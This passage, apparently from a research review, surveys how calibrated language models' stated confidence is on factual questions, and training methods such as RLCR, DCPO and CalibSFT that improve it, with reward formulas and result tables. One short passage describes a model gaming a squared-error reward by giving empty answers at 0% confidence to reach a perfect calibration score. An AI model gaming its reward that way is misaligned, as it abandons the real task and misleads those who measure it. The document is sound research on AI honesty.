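The models answered 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious or the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each question, they gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value with 95% probability. The stated confidence was therefore fixed at 95%, and the models chose how wide to make each range. If a model is well calibrated, 95% of its ranges contain the true value.

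At every effort level, the models' ranges contained the true value far less often than they should have, with shares from 9% to 44%. Larger models were less overconfident in both families, though only slightly in the GPT-5 family. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The share was 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 14.8% for the smaller GPT-5 models. The two ordinary chat models included for comparison were about as overconfident as the reasoning models.

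The larger models have an advantage partly because their estimates are more accurate. The next table gives each model's median error as a percentage of the true value.

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6% | 39.0% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 69.4% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 88.8% | 82.7% | 77.8% |
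| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.9% | – | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 24.1% | 24.4% |

Haiku's estimates were so far off that even fairly wide ranges would often have missed the true value. Its low share may therefore reflect a lack of knowledge as much as overconfidence, just as a distilled model's high ECE on SimpleQA partly reflects its low accuracy.

Effort mattered less than model size, though not for every family. All three GPT-5 models became more accurate with more thinking, and GPT-5.2's error fell by almost half. The Claude models hardly changed. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have got worse, but at low effort it gave no usable answer to 21.5% of the questions, and those it did answer were probably easier. Across all the reasoning models, ranges widened relative to the estimates as effort increased, but they contained the true value no more often. Hobor and colleagues conclude that more thinking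 has no consistent benefit. That is fair on average, but the GPT-5 models' estimates did improve.

The researchers also worked out how much wider the ranges needed to be. On some of the questions, they measured how large each model's errors were compared with its ranges, and they used the result to widen the ranges on the remaining questions. This usually brought the share of correct answers inside the ranges close to 95%. They describe the original ranges as two to five times too narrow, but their formula extends the new ranges two to five times the original width on each side of the estimate, which makes them four to ten times as wide. If the answer is a percentage, a range of 10 points would become one of 40 to 100 points, which gives very little information.

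Web search, which had helped in the climate study, made estimates worse more often than better in a small trial with 25 questions from each of four sources. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's error fell, but with so few questions the improvement could be chance. The researchers had calculated the true values from raw data and chosen statistics that don't appear word for word in published sources, so the models could not just look them up. This supports the suspicion that search helped in the climate study because the models could find the IPCC's labels online.

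### Famous and obscure subjects

None of these studies sorts its questions by how well known their subjects are. Mei and colleagues' results on SimpleQA come closest to covering rare entities, but they average over famous and obscure subjects, and longer thinking might affect the two differently. A model has learned many facts about a famous singer and could use extra reasoning to narrow down a date, but it may have only the name to work from when the subject is a minor painter.

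Hobor and colleagues' topics allow a rough comparison between familiar and specialised knowledge. When the answer was a percentage, the models' estimates were closer to the truth than a fixed guess of 50% in 88.9% of cases about personality traits, but in only 60.9% of cases from a US health survey. The models' median estimate on the health questions was 18.0%, against a true median of 40.3%. They seem to default to low estimates when they lack information about how common a condition is. But these questions are about large populations, and the paper's text doesn't compare the models' overconfidence between the two topics.

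Ghosh and colleagues separated popular from unpopular subjects with PopQA, but they tested no reasoning models. The evidence on model size is also incomplete. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are a well-matched pair for comparing sizes, but the company's SimpleQA figures for them do not include stated confidence.

The same two models would suit a direct test, since anyone can download them and vary their reasoning effort. Researchers could ask them the popular and the unpopular PopQA questions at each effort level and report mean confidence separately for right and wrong answers. If longer thinking mainly helps a model compare candidate answers it already knows, confidence in wrong answers should fall on the popular questions but stay high or rise on the unpopular ones. This pattern should be stronger in the smaller model.

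## 2025 and 2026: training models to state an accurate confidence

Several groups have changed a model's training, instead of its prompt or thinking budget, so that it loses reward when it claims 80% confidence in an answer that is probably wrong. This has greatly reduced overconfidence, even on kinds of question that the models had not trained on. It has done less to help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and that improvement has been small on rare facts.

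### A reward that ignores doubt

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess gets an average reward of p, while "I don't know" gets 0. Guessing is therefore the better strategy even when p is 0.01. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so the model isn't penalized for claiming to be 99% sure of a guess.

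In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with this reward and with its thinking mode off. Its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance. Adding ECE to accuracy suggests that its mean confidence rose from about 90% to 95%.

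### Adding the squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a simple change, which they call RLCR. The model states a confidence q with its answer, and the reward is correctness minus the squared error of that confidence. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

R = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

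E[R] = p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The part in square brackets is the expected Brier penalty, which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Substituting this gives

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is greatest when q equals p, where it is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of naming a minor painter's birthplace correctly. If it states 5%, its expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. If it states 80%, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.2² + 0.95 × 0.8² = 0.61. The usual reward averages 0.05 in both cases. Subtracting the penalty leaves an average of 0.0025 when the model states 5% and −0.56 when it states 80%.

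However, this reward favors guessing over declining to answer. A refusal, treated as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, earns 0, slightly less than the p² that an honest guess earns on average. A model trained this way should keep guessing birthplaces but state low confidence in its guesses.

Both parts of the reward are needed. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared error alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. This gave it a perfect ECE of zero, but its accuracy was also zero.

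Not every penalty that favours honesty can replace the squared error, either. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 5% chance of being right scores about −0.15 on average, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0. In a toy task of predicting the next of five outcomes, a model trained with that penalty did this almost every time. On real questions, the model trained with it didn't do this, but it was slightly less accurate than the model trained with the squared error.

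### RLCR on factual questions

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model trained only on raw text. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and they had removed none, one or both of the two needed to answer it. In a separate run, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems.

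The model wrote its reasoning and its answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.37 with the usual reward and 0.03 with RLCR, at nearly the same accuracy. The table shows the models' results on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, which were not in their training and came without paragraphs to consult.

| Training questions | Reward | SimpleQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
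|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.5% | 0.81 | 0.50 | 57.8% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| HotpotQA | Usual | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.50 | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Usual | 15.2% | 0.84 | 0.53 | 58.3% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 12.0% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 61.0% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| | RLCR after fine-tuning | 11.4% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 55.6% | 0.06 | 0.72 |

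On ordinary trivia, RLCR brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy and made it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The results on SimpleQA's hard questions are more mixed. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, the model's implied confidence was about 46%, well below the 100% seen after training with the usual reward but still far too high for a model that is right 12% of the time. Its AUROC of 0.60 is above chance but no better than the 0.61 that Zeng and colleagues measured for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was not trained for calibration.

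Training on mathematics with RLCR lowered ECE on SimpleQA from 0.84 to 0.54 but left AUROC at chance. The model became less confident overall without learning which of its answers to doubt. Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning helped with this problem. The fine-tuning data were 500 of the model's own solutions, each followed by DeepSeek-R1's analysis of the uncertainties in that solution. So a small amount of text from a larger model can improve a small model's calibration, at least if the text analyzes uncertainty.

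One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained with the usual reward named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model gave a different wrong name, but it wrote that this person was not well known in oceanography and stated 25% confidence, which would have given a reader some warning.

HotpotQA may be an imperfect way to teach this kind of doubt, because the model can often detect from the supplied text that a needed paragraph is missing, while SimpleQA requires it to detect gaps in its own memory.

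Damani and colleagues also tested how much the written analysis contributes. On average over six question sets outside the training data, the model trained with the usual reward had an ECE of 0.46, or 0.39 when they prompted it to analyse its uncertainty. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.21 with the analysis and 0.26 without it. Reasoning about uncertainty lowered ECE for both models, but changing the reward lowered it much more.

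They repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Outside the training data, RLCR again produced a higher AUROC than the usual reward, at 0.65 against 0.53 for OLMo and 0.71 against 0.62 for Qwen3. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether a full-size reasoning model would gain as much.

### Low confidence in every answer

The same study also shows how a good ECE on rare facts can mislead. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the HotpotQA model's internal activity and estimate whether each answer was right. On SimpleQA its ECE was 0.12, much better than RLCR's 0.34, but its AUROC was 0.51. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, about 91% of the answers were right and the classifier's ECE was 0.81, so its average confidence must have been around 10%. The classifier gave low confidence even to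 easy questions, so its low confidence on SimpleQA was appropriate by coincidence, not because it had detected that the questions were hard.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about obscure people and gets 7 right. If training lowers its stated confidence to 10% on every answer, its ECE is only 0.03. The user knows to distrust the answers but can't tell which seven are right, because they all have the same confidence.

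A more useful model might state 50% confidence for ten of the answers, five of them right, and 2% for the other 90, two of them right. Its ECE would be close to zero and its AUROC about 0.83. The user would find five of the seven right answers by checking only the ten at 50%. A model that always states 10% would have a similar ECE.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward, as RLCR does, reduces accuracy. A model tends to be more confident in its right answers, so training that makes those answers more frequent also tends to raise its confidence. If the model is already overconfident, the calibration part of the reward pushes its confidence down, which conflicts with the accuracy part. Damani and colleagues proved that the best possible behaviour under their reward is both accurate and calibrated.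 The two results are compatible because the conflict occurs in individual training steps, while the proof describes where training should eventually end.

Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the confidence tokens only for being close to a target. To set the target, the researchers have the model answer each question eight times. They then combine the share of right answers with whether the individual reply was right.

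With equal weights, if two of the eight answers are right, the target is 62.5% for each right answer and 12.5% for each wrong one. These targets average 25%, the model's accuracy on the question. Including the share of right answers makes the target depend less on luck, and including each answer's own outcome trains the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The confidence reward uses the absolute distance from the target, but the paper's proof of calibration assumes a rule that rewards honest probabilities, as squared distance would. With absolute distance, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by always stating the more common target. In the example, that target is 12.5%, half the model's real chance of being right.

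DCPO still outperformed RLCR on mathematics, mostly in accuracy. Across the five sets, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Its confidence also ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.914 on the 2024 AIME against 0.823 for RLCR, though that set has only 30 problems. Ma and colleagues tested mathematics and programming but no factual questions.

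A later comparison was less favourable to DCPO. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model with DCPO and with RLCR in their own set-up. RLCR was slightly more accurate in mathematics (65.3% against 64.7%), and both beat the usual reward, so there was no sign that RLCR's combined reward reduces accuracy. Separating the rewards, as DCPO does, gave no advantage outside mathematics. On eight other question sets, DCPO had an ECE of 0.324 and an AUROC of 0.681, while RLCR was slightly better on both, with 0.312 and 0.694.

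### Getting the model to try low confidences

Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models rarely state low confidence, which is another obstacle because reinforcement learning teaches a model only from the replies it generates. Before this training, three small models each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, and their confidence clustered at a few high values even when their answers were wrong.

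Their mathematics shows that the push towards a particular confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose a model chooses between 95% and 5% for an answer that has a 5% chance of being right. The expected penalties are 0.8575 and 0.0475, a difference of 0.81. If the model states 5% with probability π, the push towards that value is

π(1 − π) × 0.81

At π = 0.5 this is about 0.20, but at π = 0.01 it is only 0.008, or 25 times weaker. If a model states 5% confidence in one of every hundred replies on average and makes eight attempts per question, about 92% of the time none of the eight attempts would state it. The training would then have no low-confidence reply to compare with the high-confidence ones.

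Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning:

- The model answers each training question 50 times.
- Each reply gets a new confidence, halfway between the share of right answers and that reply's own outcome (100% or 0%).
- The researchers select equal numbers of replies at each confidence level, because 61% of the new values would otherwise be exactly 0% or 100%.
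- The model trains on the confidence in every reply, but on the reasoning and the answer only where the answer is right.

For example, if 10 of 50 answers are right, the right answers get a stated confidence of 60% and the wrong ones get 10%. This lets the model practise stating low confidence without also learning to repeat its mistakes.

All the training questions were mathematical. The next table gives averages for Qwen3-8B on the eight other sets, four of which are collections of short factual questions, including TriviaQA and PopQA. ReDoubt, CoCA and C3RL are other methods that reward accurate confidence.

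| Reinforcement learning | Without CalibSFT: ECE | AUROC | With CalibSFT: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 0.657 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.312 | 0.694 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 0.324 | 0.681 | 0.173 | 0.728 |
| ReDoubt | 0.240 | 0.699 | 0.189 | 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.241 | 0.668 | 0.189 | 0.712 |
| C3RL | 0.480 | 0.622 | 0.174 | 0.630 |

In the first row, confidence again fell without becoming more informative. CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE, but the model's confidence separated correct from incorrect answers less well than before. Reinforcement learning restored that separation. Combining the two gave a much lower ECE than reinforcement learning alone and raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.05.

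These averages also include sets that test reasoning or reading, so they are only a rough guide to factual recall. A separate test of the much smaller Gemma4-E2B used NQOpen, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. Adding CalibSFT to RLCR lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.228 but raised AUROC only from 0.769 to 0.771, so nearly all of the improvement was in the general level of confidence.

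The format of the stated confidence also affected the results in these tests. Trained with RLCR alone, Qwen3-8B had a lower ECE outside mathematics when it chose between "low", "medium" and "high" than when it gave a probability to two decimals (0.241 against 0.328). But the labels were less effective at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.642 against 0.687. Yoon and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was better calibrated with labelled classes but separated correct from incorrect answers better with bare numbers.

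### Copying the confidence from hidden states

RLCR, DCPO and CalibSFT train a model's stated confidence on whether its answers are right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* instead trains it on the estimates of a classifier applied to the model's internal activity. For Qwen3-14B, those estimates were far better calibrated than the model's own statements. Yao and colleagues class Qwen3-14B as a distilled model, so this is the most direct test of whether training can correct a distilled model's confidence on factual questions. The researchers also tested Ministral-3-8B, a small reasoning model from Mistral.

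The researchers trained the classifier on TriviaQA. Then they had the reasoning model answer each training question 20 times, replaced the confidence in its replies with the classifier's estimate, and fine-tuned a base model from the same family on 10,000 of the edited replies. The finished model states its confidence in words and numbers without using the classifier.

In one reply, Qwen3-14B named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow. The classifier's estimate was 66%, so the researchers changed every 85 in the reply to 66 and left the rest of the text alone. They used another language model to discard replies whose wording didn't fit the new number, such as "definitely true" beside 35%.

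The best-performing version gives every reply to a question the same confidence, the average of the classifier's 20 estimates. The table compares it with two alternatives. One converts old confidence values to new ones using a fixed rule fitted on TriviaQA. The other fine-tunes the model in the same way but uses the share of right answers to each question as the new confidence. The last two columns are averages over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and *SimpleQA Verified*, none of which the researchers used in training.

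| Model | Source of confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | Other sets: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Original statement | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| | Fixed conversion | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| | Fine-tuning on share right | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| | Fine-tuning on hidden states | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Original statement | 0.247 | 0.669 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
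| | Fixed conversion | 0.020 | 0.669 | 0.316 | 0.636 |
| | Fine-tuning on share right | 0.123 | 0.826 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| | Fine-tuning on hidden states | 0.031 | 0.894 | 0.089 | 0.789 |

The fixed conversion halved ECE on the other sets but left AUROC unchanged, because it can lower confidence but can't change how answers rank. Fine-tuning on hidden states improved both measures, even on questions outside the training data. This is the strongest evidence so far that small reasoning models can learn to state a more informative confidence about facts. Fine-tuning the reasoning model instead of a base model worked nearly as well for Qwen, with an ECE of 0.135 and an AUROC of 0.774 when each reply kept its own estimate.

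The classifier's estimates are better training material than the share of right answers, even though the share measures the model's accuracy on each question more precisely. To find out why, the researchers mixed the two for Qwen. Keeping the order of the shares but using the classifier's range of values left ECE on the other sets at 0.233. ECE fell to 0.145 when they kept the classifier's order but used the values of the shares. Their explanation is that the classifier's order reflects information already in the hidden state, which the model can learn to report for new questions, while the shares also vary for reasons not reflected in the hidden state, and the model can only memorise that variation.

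The rarest facts are still a problem. On *SimpleQA Verified*, where Qwen3-14B was right about 7% of the time, the training cut the model's ECE from 0.661 to about a fifth of that. But the classifier was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones there, at least for Ministral, with an AUROC of 0.628 compared with 0.531 for the original stated confidence. A model trained to copy the classifier's estimates is unlikely to rank its answers much better than the classifier does.

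The classifier mainly distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't. It was much worse at picking out the right answers among several to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen. This matters little to a user who gets one answer to each question, but it means the estimate depends more on the topic than on the answer.

The method also fails when a model gives the same wrong answer consistently. The researchers shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions and selected cases where Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong answer every time. The classifier still assigned those answers an average confidence of 67%, and every other source of confidence gave between 65% and 89%. If a model has learned to associate a minor Algerian painter with Algiers this consistently, its hidden state may contain no sign of uncertainty for training to bring out.
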